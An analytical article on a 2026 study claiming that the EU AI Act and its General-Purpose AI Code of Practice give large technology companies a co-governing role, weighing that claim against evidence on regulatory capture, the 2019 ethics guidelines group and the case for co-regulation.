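# Big Tech's role in the European Union's AI rules: the 2026 warning and the evidence for it

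## The warning and the rules it concerns

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 and is applying in stages. The Act places binding duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, but states many of them in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) explains in more detail how companies can meet these duties. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and they took part in the process that produced it. In August 2026 two researchers argued that this arrangement gives the largest technology companies a share in governing themselves.

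### What the researchers argued

The peer-reviewed journal *Internet Policy Review* published the study, *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026), on 21 August 2026. The study compares the AI Act, the Code and a set of EU ethics guidelines from 2019. Alvaro Oleart works at the Université libre de Bruxelles, and Alejandro Flores Moleón at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Italy and the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. They use "Big Tech" broadly, to cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia as well as the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

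Their argument is roughly that the EU treats the dangers of AI as technical problems, which companies can manage through tests, documents and monitoring. Because the companies have the expertise and the infrastructure, the EU relies on them to turn legal duties into working procedures and to carry those procedures out. A company in this position is a "co-steward", subject to regulation while also helping to define and carry it out. On this view, the more indispensable such companies appear, the better they can press their own preferences on public authorities. The focus on technical compliance also leaves out political questions, such as who bears the environmental burden of AI.

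Ten days later, on 31 August, CircleID, a news site about internet infrastructure and governance, covered the argument in *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. The headline presented the link as cause and effect, but the article was more careful and described co-stewardship as the researchers' interpretation. The study is also more cautious in some places than in others. Its abstract refers to "risks" of capture and of reliance on private infrastructure, while a later passage states flatly that the Code "institutionalises dependence on corporate infrastructures".

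On 14 September, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) made a related argument in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, part of a series published with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of AI companies. They wrote that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value flows to American AI developers and to "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. They attributed this to the structure of the market, not to the AI Act, and counted deregulation among the remedies from Brussels that would not solve the problem. Their argument therefore does not show that the AI rules made Europe's position worse.

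The warning therefore contains four separate claims:

- Large technology companies take part in regulating themselves.
- They had more influence on the rules than other participants did.
- Europe depends on their infrastructure.
- The rules deepen that dependence.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Records of meetings, drafts and signatures can establish whether companies took part. Influence is harder to establish because it requires comparing the final text with what the companies wanted and what everyone else wanted. Evidence of dependence comes from market shares, contracts and the cost of switching suppliers, and dependence could exist even if the EU had never passed an AI law.

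The claim that the rules deepen dependence is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires some reason to think that Europe relies on these companies more than it would under different rules or none. One such reason would be compliance costs that only the largest companies can afford. But rules could also reduce dependence. A rule that forces companies to hand over information might leave public authorities less reliant on what the companies choose to tell them.

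### The institutions and the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to the chronology at europeansources.info, the Council adopted its general approach in December 2022 and the Parliament its negotiating position in June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, which the Parliament endorsed in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

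The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of the Commission, although its name suggests an independent agency. The legal text at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Legally, then, the same institution organises cooperation with AI companies and enforces the law against them. It also has its own political goals for European industry. National authorities supervise most other AI products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates that the Commission has exclusive competence for general-purpose models.

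Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products that people use, and sorts them by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The next category covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who can get a loan. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

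Lighter duties apply where the main danger is deception. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. All other AI systems carry no specific duties under these tiers. The European Commission's FAQ gives an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems fall into this last group.

General-purpose models do not fit this scheme because they have no single use by which to classify them. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Companies can build the same model into a homework helper, a hiring tool or a customer service line. The Act therefore gives the providers of these models a separate set of duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models and adopt a policy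 for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for openly licensed models.

Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, the definition covers models whose reach has a significant impact on the EU market. It also covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that depend on one model.

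The Code covers only these duties for general-purpose models, so the argument about co-stewards is most concrete for one important part of the Act. Signing a code of practice does not allow a company to sell a social scoring system, which the Act bans.

### A law, a code and a standard

Three kinds of text tell a provider what to do, and they differ in authorship and in legal force.

| Text | Who writes it | What legal force it has |
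|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and the Council amend and adopt | It binds every company within its scope |
| The Code | Independent experts, with comments from providers and others, in a process that the AI Office ran | Voluntary; following it helps a provider to show compliance |
| A harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; following it creates a legal presumption of compliance |

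Harmonised standards carry more legal weight in a dispute than codes of practice. The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) presumes that a model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a published standard that covers them. An authority that disagrees has to overcome that presumption. The 2026 amendment describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they grant no presumption of conformity. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence, but the Commission can still conclude that the company has broken the law.

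A provider can also decline both routes and use "alternative adequate means" to demonstrate compliance, according to the passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It would then have to make its own case to the Commission from the beginning, so "voluntary" needs some qualification. According to the think tank Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), voluntary codes under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, can similarly have legal consequences in practice because they operate within a framework of binding duties.

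Independent experts prepared the Code with input from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups, academics and member states, according to the Commission's account, which CircleID relays. The companies did not draft the Code. Neither did the Commission, as Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* points out in an article about a law professor who played a key role in the process.

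The resulting code contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The Commission, a public body, also makes the final judgement on a code. It must assess whether the code covers the legal duties and publish its assessment, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member state representatives. Companies could still have strongly influenced the text, but only through other people's decisions.

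### Co-regulation and regulatory capture

In co-regulation, the law sets the aim and the regulated businesses help to write or apply the details. For example, a city might pass a law requiring restaurants to keep food safe without specifying how cold a refrigerator must be. It then invites restaurant owners, doctors and consumer groups to help write a code covering temperatures, cleaning times and records, and its inspectors check kitchens against that code. The city gains practical knowledge that its own staff lack, but some of its advice on refrigerator temperatures comes from owners who pay to run the refrigerators and so have a financial interest in the standard.

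Now suppose that the large restaurant chains want to save electricity, so they persuade the city to allow a warmer temperature than is safe, and more diners fall ill. This is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it by two conditions: a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and it results from the industry's influence on policymakers.

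A strict rule can also be harmful. If restaurant chains persuade regulators to require expensive cooling equipment that adds no safety, small restaurants close and the chains take their customers. Economists studied this kind of capture first. It matters for AI too, because a company can gain from a strict rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Capture can happen through pressure. The chains might pay for the mayor's election campaign, threaten to close restaurants or offer inspectors better-paid jobs. It can also happen through information, if only the chains have measured how quickly food spoils and they share only the reassuring results. Shared ideas can also lead to capture, even without threats or withheld results. Inspectors and managers who trained together may come to see food safety as a matter of temperatures and logbooks, and not ask about cooks who come to work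 ill because they have no sick pay.

Wei and colleagues divided these routes further, into 15 mechanisms, and interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about which ones AI companies use in the United States. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and control over information in nine. These answers reflect where informed people outside the companies see influence at work, but they don't measure how far any of the mechanisms changed a European rule.

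Oleart and Flores Moleón mention lobbying budgets and the companies' advantage in expertise, but they mainly argue that EU institutions have absorbed Silicon Valley's habit of treating social problems as technical ones. Capture through shared ideas is the hardest form to prove, because when officials and companies hold the same view, the officials may have taken it from the companies, both may have reached it separately, or it may be correct.

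Companies can take part in regulation without capturing it. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge and a better view of what companies are doing. If the restaurant chains argue for a safe temperature and the city adopts it, they have influenced the rule and the diners are better off. A bad rule can also exist without capture, for example if the city picks an unsafe temperature by mistake.

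Showing capture in the EU's AI rules would therefore require evidence that companies changed an outcome and that the change harmed the public. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the harm because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict. For example, someone who cares most about safety may see a shorter list of mandatory tests as capture, while someone who wants European start-ups to survive may consider it sensible.

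## How the August 2026 study was done and what it shows

Oleart and Flores Moleón closely read the 2019 guidelines, the AI Act and the Code. They did not interview officials, follow meetings or compare drafts. They looked for the picture of AI that the texts share and the role companies have in it. They rely on earlier theory, some of it backed by its own evidence, to move from this reading to a claim about corporate power.

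### How ideas can give companies power

The study takes the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from a 2009 article by Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim on nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The term means a widely shared vision of a desirable future that institutions uphold and that science and technology should make possible. If one government sees nuclear power as a route to national independence and another sees it mainly as a danger to contain, they will fund different research and write different safety laws, and in each country the choices will look like common sense. Such a vision can rule out alternatives without anyone having to argue against them.

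According to the study, the EU's vision of AI is "technosolutionist", a term that goes back to the writer Evgeny Morozov's criticism of technical fixes for social problems. For example, a city worried about burglary might buy cameras and prediction software and never discuss why burglary is rising. The software may work, but the technical approach draws attention away from the causes.

To explain why companies would gain power, the study draws on Kausche and Weiss's *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* (2025), which examined how Google and Meta influenced the Digital Services Act. Kausche and Weiss describe two sources of power. One is a company's position as the provider of something society can't easily replace, such as a search engine. The other is its reputation as a neutral expert, which helps it define the problem and therefore decide which solutions look reasonable.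 They also argue that when a regulator and companies share the work of regulation, power tends to shift towards whoever carries out the rules.

The study is based on 214 documents, including internal notes of lobbying meetings, some of which the researchers obtained through requests for access. They found that representatives of the two European commissioners most involved had 13 relevant meetings with Google and 11 with Meta. Early discussion of the law had pointed towards making platforms more liable for illegal content that users post. Both companies argued for "responsibility" instead of liability. Members of the European Parliament later adopted the word, and platforms kept their general exemption from liability.

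Kausche and Weiss call the result "weak" capture because the public is better off than under the old law of 2000 but worse off than it could have been. Companies got what they wanted, but part of the outcome may have another explanation, because others sometimes wanted the same things. The Commission decided against a general duty to monitor content partly because such a duty could limit users' freedom of expression. Oleart and Rone (2025), in *Reversing the Privatisation of the Public Sphere*, also note that limited liability was a legal principle before social media existed, and that civil society groups campaigning against online surveillance had often sided with Silicon Valley.

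The argument also needs some adjustment to fit AI. Platforms act as intermediaries between the regulator and the public under the Digital Services Act by policing what other people post, whereas a provider under the AI Act is mostly responsible for its own model. The provider has less of a role in governing others, although thousands of smaller companies may build products on its model and depend on its choices.

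Obendiek and Seidl (2023), in *The (False) promise of solutionism*, start from the dilemma that public authorities need competent partners, but more competent partners are harder to control. How an authority handles this depends partly on whether it believes that it needs the company or that the company shares its goals. Companies have good reason to encourage both beliefs, and according to Obendiek and Seidl, they do so by promising a technical fix that is both profitable and good for the public.

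One of their cases is Palantir, an American data analysis company that sells software to police forces. Its chief executive denied any contradiction between data protection and fighting terrorism. An EU official told the researchers that security officials were often "mesmerised" by Palantir's technology and only later thought seriously about what to use it for. Europol, the EU's police agency, decided not to extend its contract with Palantir after "repeated performance failures", in the Commission's words, but other European police forces kept buying its software. Obendiek and Seidl see these continued purchases as a sign that persuasion counted for more than performance. Europol planned to build a replacement under its own direction, which shows that an authority can also become disillusioned and leave.

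Their other case is Gaia-X, a project meant to give Europe an alternative to the large foreign cloud providers. Germany's economics ministry scaled down its original plans after American companies objected, and foreign companies came to dominate the project's technical groups. The researchers drew on documents and ten interviews. They mainly document how companies use such arguments, and consider it plausible and likely, but not established, that the arguments changed officials' minds.

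Neither of these works is about the AI Act, but both contain evidence of what companies said to officials. Oleart and Flores Moleón apply the explanation from these works to the AI Act without collecting the same kind of evidence. They also misquote Kausche and Weiss, and credit them with a passage about companies becoming the "leaders" of regulation that Kausche and Weiss had quoted from Abbott and colleagues. The slips don't change the meaning, but they matter more here than they would elsewhere because wording is the study's main evidence.

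### Three texts and eight dimensions

An expert group appointed by the Commission wrote the 2019 text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The researchers marked relevant passages in all three texts and sorted them under eight headings, a procedure known as coding. They took the headings from the theory, but also left room for patterns that they had not expected. The eight dimensions are:

- **Desired future:** what kind of society AI should help to bring about.
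- **Geopolitics:** what the text says about global competition, European autonomy and leadership.
- **Narrative justification:** which values justify intervention, such as security, trust or competitiveness.
- **Responsible actor:** who has the legitimate task of governing or applying AI.
- **Problem or solution:** whether AI appears as a source of risk, a remedy or both.
- **Related issues:** which policy areas the text connects with AI.
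- **Risk:** which kinds of threat it identifies.
- **Function of AI:** what AI should do in practice.

The "responsible actor" dimension matters most for the claim that companies have become co-stewards. The study's results for it are roughly as follows.

| Text | Who is responsible, according to the study |
|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | EU institutions and civil society together, with roles for developers, executives, regulators and citizens |
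| 2024 AI Act | Mostly the providers and users of AI systems, plus individuals, who should acquire "AI literacy" |
| 2025 Code | Signatories, which design safety measures, monitor risks and report on them under the AI Office's oversight |

The evidence on the Code is good. Signatories write their own safety frameworks and set the criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They must also assign clear responsibilities within the company, for example to a chief risk officer. A company that does this helps carry out the regulation, even though the AI Office can object.

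The Act is harder to interpret. The study considers it significant that the Act never mentions Big Tech companies and uses only the term "providers". But laws normally apply to categories, and the Act has a category for the most powerful models. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that the threshold for this category is currently 10²⁵ computing operations. Such a threshold singles out the largest developers without naming them.

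The study's table entry for the Act also leaves out public authorities, although the coding scheme allowed EU institutions and the AI Office as answers. The table therefore doesn't show that the Act gives anyone the power to punish a company. As Crum describes, national authorities can evaluate AI systems they consider risky and impose demands or prohibitions on the provider. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover.

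This may be due to the choice of passages. The researchers say they analysed both recitals and articles, but every passage of the Act they quote comes from the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims. Recitals are a sensible place to look for a vision of the future, but the articles and annexes matter more for the question of who governs AI because they contain the legal duties and powers.

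One recital allows simpler compliance for small companies "without prejudice to Union copyright law", which means that copyright law stays as it is. But the study presents the same sentence as a sign that some copyright law might be relaxed for these companies.

### From ethical debate to documentation

The main finding is that the three texts differ on what makes AI trustworthy. The 2019 guidelines name four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They warn that no ethics code can replace ethical reasoning about particular situations. They also propose to keep revising the approach through pilot projects in selected organisations and a public exercise for anyone interested.

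Under the Code, a provider earns trust by describing its model. It must write a Model Report, track changes between versions and record the results of evaluations such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Oleart and Flores Moleón call this "administrative humanism". The Code treats risk similarly. A provider evaluates its model, estimates the risk, releases the model only if the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria, and continues monitoring after release. Nothing in this cycle requires anyone to ask whether the public wants such a model or who would profit from it.

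The researchers see a similar tendency in the Act's emphasis on AI literacy. Expecting people to learn how to make informed decisions about AI shifts part of the responsibility for avoiding harm from the companies to them. The researchers also argue that the Act treats AI as inevitable and generally good. The Act's bans don't fit this description very well. In prohibiting social scoring, for example, legislators decided that this use of AI should not exist, however thoroughly a company tests and documents it.

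Another, simpler explanation for some of the difference between the texts is that they serve different purposes. An advisory group can write freely about ethical reasoning because nobody has to enforce its guidelines. A compliance code must tell companies what to do in terms that an official can check. In the earlier restaurant example, a charter of good hospitality would sound more open-minded than a refrigerator log even if the same people had written both.

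Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge that the three texts are not equivalent, but still read them as stages in a gradual evolution. They describe the Act as the culmination, although the Code came a year later. A better test of gradual evolution would compare texts of the same kind, such as successive drafts of the Code, or the 2019 guidelines and later EU ethics guidelines.

The sequence also doesn't suggest that companies caused the change. The expert group behind the 2019 guidelines also included people from industry, yet its text is the most open of the three, according to the study. Companies may gain influence by taking part in the drafting, but their involvement evidently doesn't always produce a technocratic document.

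### What the texts leave out

The Act promotes "human-centric" AI without defining the term. The researchers ask whether the humans meant are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg or the badly paid workers who label data for AI systems. They think the term hides the conflicts between companies and the rest of society by suggesting that AI can benefit everyone at once. They call it "political bullshit", meaning language intended to deceive the public and avoid difficult trade-offs.

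Readers can easily check that the term is vague, but deceit is a claim about the drafters' intentions, and the article offers no evidence about those. Vague terms are also common in laws that a parliament and 27 governments have to agree on. *Between Principle and Practice* (Mesarčík and Slosiarová, 2026) gives a milder assessment. It compares the Act with the principles of digital humanism, a movement that wants technology to protect people and strengthen democracy, and finds that the Act takes up some of these principles, for instance through its attention to fundamental rights, but fulfils them only in part.

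The study also examines AI's effects on the environment and workers. Data centres need electricity and water, and AI companies rely on large numbers of people to label data and filter harmful material. The study cites reporting that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for such work on ChatGPT. The 2019 guidelines included social and environmental well-being among their main concerns, but the researchers find nothing comparable in the Act or the Code. Crum similarly observes that the Act does not address AI's potential effect on workers and jobs.

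The researchers' claim about the environment is too strong. They write that the Act contains "no acknowledgement" of the direct material consequences of AI development, including its environmental impact. But Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, though it does not limit that consumption. The researchers could reasonably respond that this proves their point, since the Act has turned a political question into another documentation requirement, but that is different from saying the Act ignores the issue.

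### Where the conclusions outrun the evidence

From these findings, Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that large companies are now "co-producers" of regulation in sensitive areas such as systemic risk. They mention companies' role in designing codes of conduct, their privileged access to regulatory forums, and their ability to turn their own methods into "best practices". The Code does show that signatories carry out much of the risk management. The claim of privileged access concerns what happened in meetings, which the three texts do not record.

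In the conclusion, the researchers also say they observed Big Tech's role in content moderation and in carrying out international sanctions. None of the three texts is about either subject, and neither appears in the study's table of results. Both researchers have written about EU policy on disinformation, and some of the coding scheme seems to fit that subject better. For example, it lists "detecting harmful content" among the functions a text might attribute to AI.

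Their definition of Big Tech is also a problem. It is broad but omits Meta, which they name elsewhere in the article as one of the biggest spenders on lobbying in Brussels. The researchers also say that these corporations overwhelmingly rely on "surveillance capitalism", meaning a business built on collecting data about people's behaviour. That describes Google's advertising business quite well but fits Nvidia poorly, since Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the researchers themselves note that Apple earns most of its money from devices. Companies that sell advertising, chips and access to AI models may want quite different things from a regulator.

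The study's statement that the Digital Omnibus package "has not yet been adopted" was out of date when the study appeared on 21 August 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the adoption of the AI part on 29 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 27 July as the date it entered into force. The package also has a part on data, so the sentence may have been meant to cover both. The error doesn't affect the reading of the three older texts, but it means that the study discusses a proposal where a reader in August would have needed the final law. The study interprets the Omnibus as an acceleration of the EU's existing approach. Flores and Oleart deal with the Omnibus separately in a conference paper, *When AI-First Becomes Rights-Last*.

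Capture through shared ideas is also hard to prove for particular rules. Companies may have lobbied for the rule that signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk, or the experts who wrote the Code may have concluded by themselves that nobody yet knows enough to set one threshold for every model. The wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would need lobbying records and successive drafts, the kind of material that Kausche and Weiss used for the Digital Services Act.

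The texts also provide little information about enforcement. Officials could file a Model Report without reading it, which would make the duty to write one a formality, or they could use it as evidence for a fine. Much depends on how many staff they have. Kausche and Weiss cite a figure of about 123 full-time Commission employees enforcing the Digital Services Act, at a time when Meta and TikTok each had more than 1,000 people working on its implementation. Similar figures for the AI Office would be better evidence of whether it depends on companies than the wording of the Code is.

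Finally, the article reports no test of agreement between coders. In such a test, two people sort the same passages separately and calculate how often they agree. Interpretive researchers often skip this step because they are offering a reading for others to debate, not a measurement. The article gives the source of most passages, but it refers to a codebook without printing the rules, so it is hard to know whether someone with a different theory would have filled in the table the same way.

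### The alternatives that the researchers propose

The study calls for "democratic and decolonial counterweights" to Big Tech and does not propose amendments to the AI Act. The first steps would be to oppose the business model based on mass data collection and to reverse private control over digital technology. "Decolonial" refers to the workers and resources outside Europe on which AI depends, and to the researchers' objection to the EU presenting itself as the natural leader of global regulation. The researchers reject the idea of an AI race with the United States and China, so they do not want Europe to win one.

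Their criticisms lead to some more practical preferences. They favour public deliberation over technical reports, and would make large companies liable instead of asking individuals to become more literate. They also want regulation to account for the harm AI does to the environment and workers. A legislator could turn each of these into a rule, but the article leaves out who would deliberate, at what stage, and what would happen if the public disagreed with the experts.

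For a fuller account, the study refers to Oleart and Rone's work on social media. They argue that European regulation has treated the symptoms of disinformation and left the business model alone. Breaking up the largest companies would not be enough, they say, because it could create several smaller companies with the same model. They want Europe to foster democratic alternatives at every technical level, from infrastructure to the services people use, and consider this inseparable from a wider socialist transformation of the EU.

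This position is coherent, but it goes well beyond better AI rules. A reader can accept that the Code gives companies too much discretion and still prefer a stricter Code to socialism. The proposals also leave a practical problem unsolved, because even a publicly owned AI developer would know more about its models than the officials supervising it, and they would still need a way to check its work.

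### The case for co-regulation

As of early December 2026, no scholar appears to have published a reply to the study. Other writers disagree about what is wrong with the Act. Ericson, Carli and colleagues take a position close to that of Oleart and Flores Moleón, arguing that AI policy, including the Act, puts economic growth and innovation before justice and collective welfare. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, posted on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Act regulates too much and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. It also argues that the Omnibus changed little except the timetable.

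Crum offers the most useful alternative reading, although he wrote a year before the study and addressed a different question, whether the AI Act would set the standard for the rest of the world. He doubts it, and sees the Act as an example of "experimentalist governance". In this theory, which comes from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, regulators respond to a problem that nobody fully understands by agreeing on broad goals, trying different methods, comparing the results and revising their rules. Seen this way, the procedures and open terms that Oleart and Flores Moleón criticise are a reasonable response to uncertainty.

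When the EU regulated online privacy, it could build on established law and a fairly clear idea of the harm. It had no comparable experience with AI. If legislators had written a fixed list of safety tests into the Act in 2024, developers could have trained their models to pass those tests, new dangers would have fallen outside the list, and every correction would have needed another agreement between the Parliament and the Council. A procedural law is easier to adapt. It requires companies to test their models and justify their decisions, and the resulting documents can help the authorities write better rules later.

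Crum also uses uncertainty to explain why the companies help write codes of practice, alongside public agencies, civil society and academics. If officials wrote the detailed rules without the companies, they would be more independent, but they might demand tests that measure the wrong thing. Legislators wrote firm rules, such as the bans, where they were sure of what they wanted.

Crum also gives a reason companies might want effective regulation. A hospital will hesitate to buy a diagnostic system if only the seller vouches for its safety. Public rules can create trust that companies cannot create by themselves, so a shared interest between regulators and industry need not be a sign of capture. *The European constitutional way to address disinformation* likewise presents co-regulation as a deliberate part of a distinctive European model, alongside procedural safeguards and risk regulation.

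Crum's view of the market is more questionable. He expects AI to be less concentrated than social media, because customers can switch models fairly easily and governments, as major buyers, can set conditions. If he is right, no single company would be indispensable, and an important part of Kausche and Weiss's explanation would not apply. But many different AI products could still run on a few models and data centres, and Crum himself notes that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have close ties to the established technology companies.

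The two readings lead to different expectations, so later events can help decide between them. If the Act is a learning process, the AI Office should revise the requirements as it gains experience, sometimes against the companies' wishes, and it should be able to check what they report. If Oleart and Flores Moleón are right, changes to the rules will mostly follow the companies' existing practices. Crum does not assume the experiment will succeed. He expects fines only after a long exchange with the company concerned, and thinks some of the Act's provisions may remain a "dead letter".

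## 2018 to 2024: from ethics guidelines to the AI Act

Companies were helping to write European AI policy years before the Code existed. In June 2018 the Commission set up an advisory body, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. Several members later told journalists how the group had worked, and their accounts give some evidence of what companies asked for in the guidelines and what they got.

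### Who sat in the expert group

The European Commission planned for up to 30 members in its call for an expert group on AI. It then appointed 52 people from business, universities and civil society, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobby associations, and only four experts in ethics.

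Other counts differ slightly because the membership changed. In 2022, Breton told the European Parliament that the final group had 23 people from industry, 17 from universities and 10 from civil society and public bodies (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a total of 56, which probably includes people who joined or left partway through.

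| Source | Members | From industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta, companies only | 52 | 23 | 44% |
| Klöver and Fanta, with lobby associations | 52 | 26 | 50% |
| Breton, final composition | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 46% |

Industry therefore held a little under half of the seats, or exactly half on the broadest count. But "industry" included much more than Big Tech. BMW, Orange and the online retailer Zalando had members, and a carmaker that buys AI may want the developer to carry the legal burden, while the developer wants the buyer to carry it. Google and IBM had their own seats. Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft were represented by DigitalEurope, a trade association whose director was a member.

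Breton explained that the group also had to advise on investment and needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. Smuha, who had coordinated the group at the Commission, adds in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that companies would be the ones applying the guidelines. These are good reasons to include some companies, but they don't explain why companies needed almost half the seats. According to internal documents that EUobserver obtained, the Commission had first planned for fewer corporate members and more from civil society. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up.

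Among the other members, EUobserver found at least nine academics and civil society representatives whose institutions had funding ties to Big Tech. One was the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft. Floridi said that funders had no influence on his work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that funding can have an effect even if it changes nobody's mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for posts the industry pays for. Breton said the Commission had checked the independent experts' declarations of interest, but the Commission refused to give them to EUobserver.

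### What the guidelines asked for

The group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019. They defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and turned their four ethical principles into seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make their own decisions and supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, resists attacks and has a fallback plan.
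- **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and control its quality.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and understand how the system reached a decision.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
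- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

Another chapter turned the requirements into questions for developers. Organisations tested the questions until December 2019, and the group released a revised self-assessment checklist in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. Developers could ignore the checklist without legal penalty.

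### The charge of "ethics washing"

The best-known critic of the guidelines was a member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides dated 19 March 2019, about three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated". He later accused companies of "ethics washing", or encouraging long debates about ethics to delay or prevent binding rules. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he extended the charge to academic research that companies fund. Haggstrom (2019), a mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final version, agreed with him.

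In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best text on the subject in the world.

His main evidence concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for Zalando, to propose some. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, then instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed.

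Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, separately told Klöver and Fanta that DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had worked to remove the term "red lines". Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment to them. *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*, an article reposted by the Michael Dukakis Institute, reports her saying that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry. It also reports that Microsoft welcomed the choice of "concerns" over "red lines". DigitalEurope praised the group as "very diverse" in its *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

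This is fairly good evidence of influence, because companies made a specific demand and the text changed to match it. But the main witnesses had lost the argument, and part of their idea survived. Under the final guidelines, developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. This leaves the judgement to whoever is developing the system, whereas a red line would have ruled out a use in advance.

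Companies did not win every argument. Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, but other members refused. Two academics, Floridi and Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave over a section on long-term risks such as superintelligence, which the group then reduced to a footnote. Smuha also recalls that members often did not split by industry, academia and civil society on the most controversial points.

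Smuha answers the charge of ethics washing partly on procedural grounds, arguing that critics should blame the Commission, not the group, for the guidelines being non-binding, because the Commission had asked for that. The group also worked by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views, and anyone could have written a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, including Metzinger. But a consensus rule also makes a threat to leave more effective, and makes it easier for companies to keep a sentence out of the text. According to Metzinger, that is how the red lines disappeared.

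Smuha's other argument is stronger. The guidelines state that they are not a substitute for regulation, and in June 2019 the same group recommended considering binding rules, including mandatory audits and advance oversight for AI that significantly affects people's lives. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so if companies had hoped that ethics guidelines would prevent a law, they failed.

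The tech companies may have gained some time. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing possible laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The pause lasted months, and nobody knows whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without the group.

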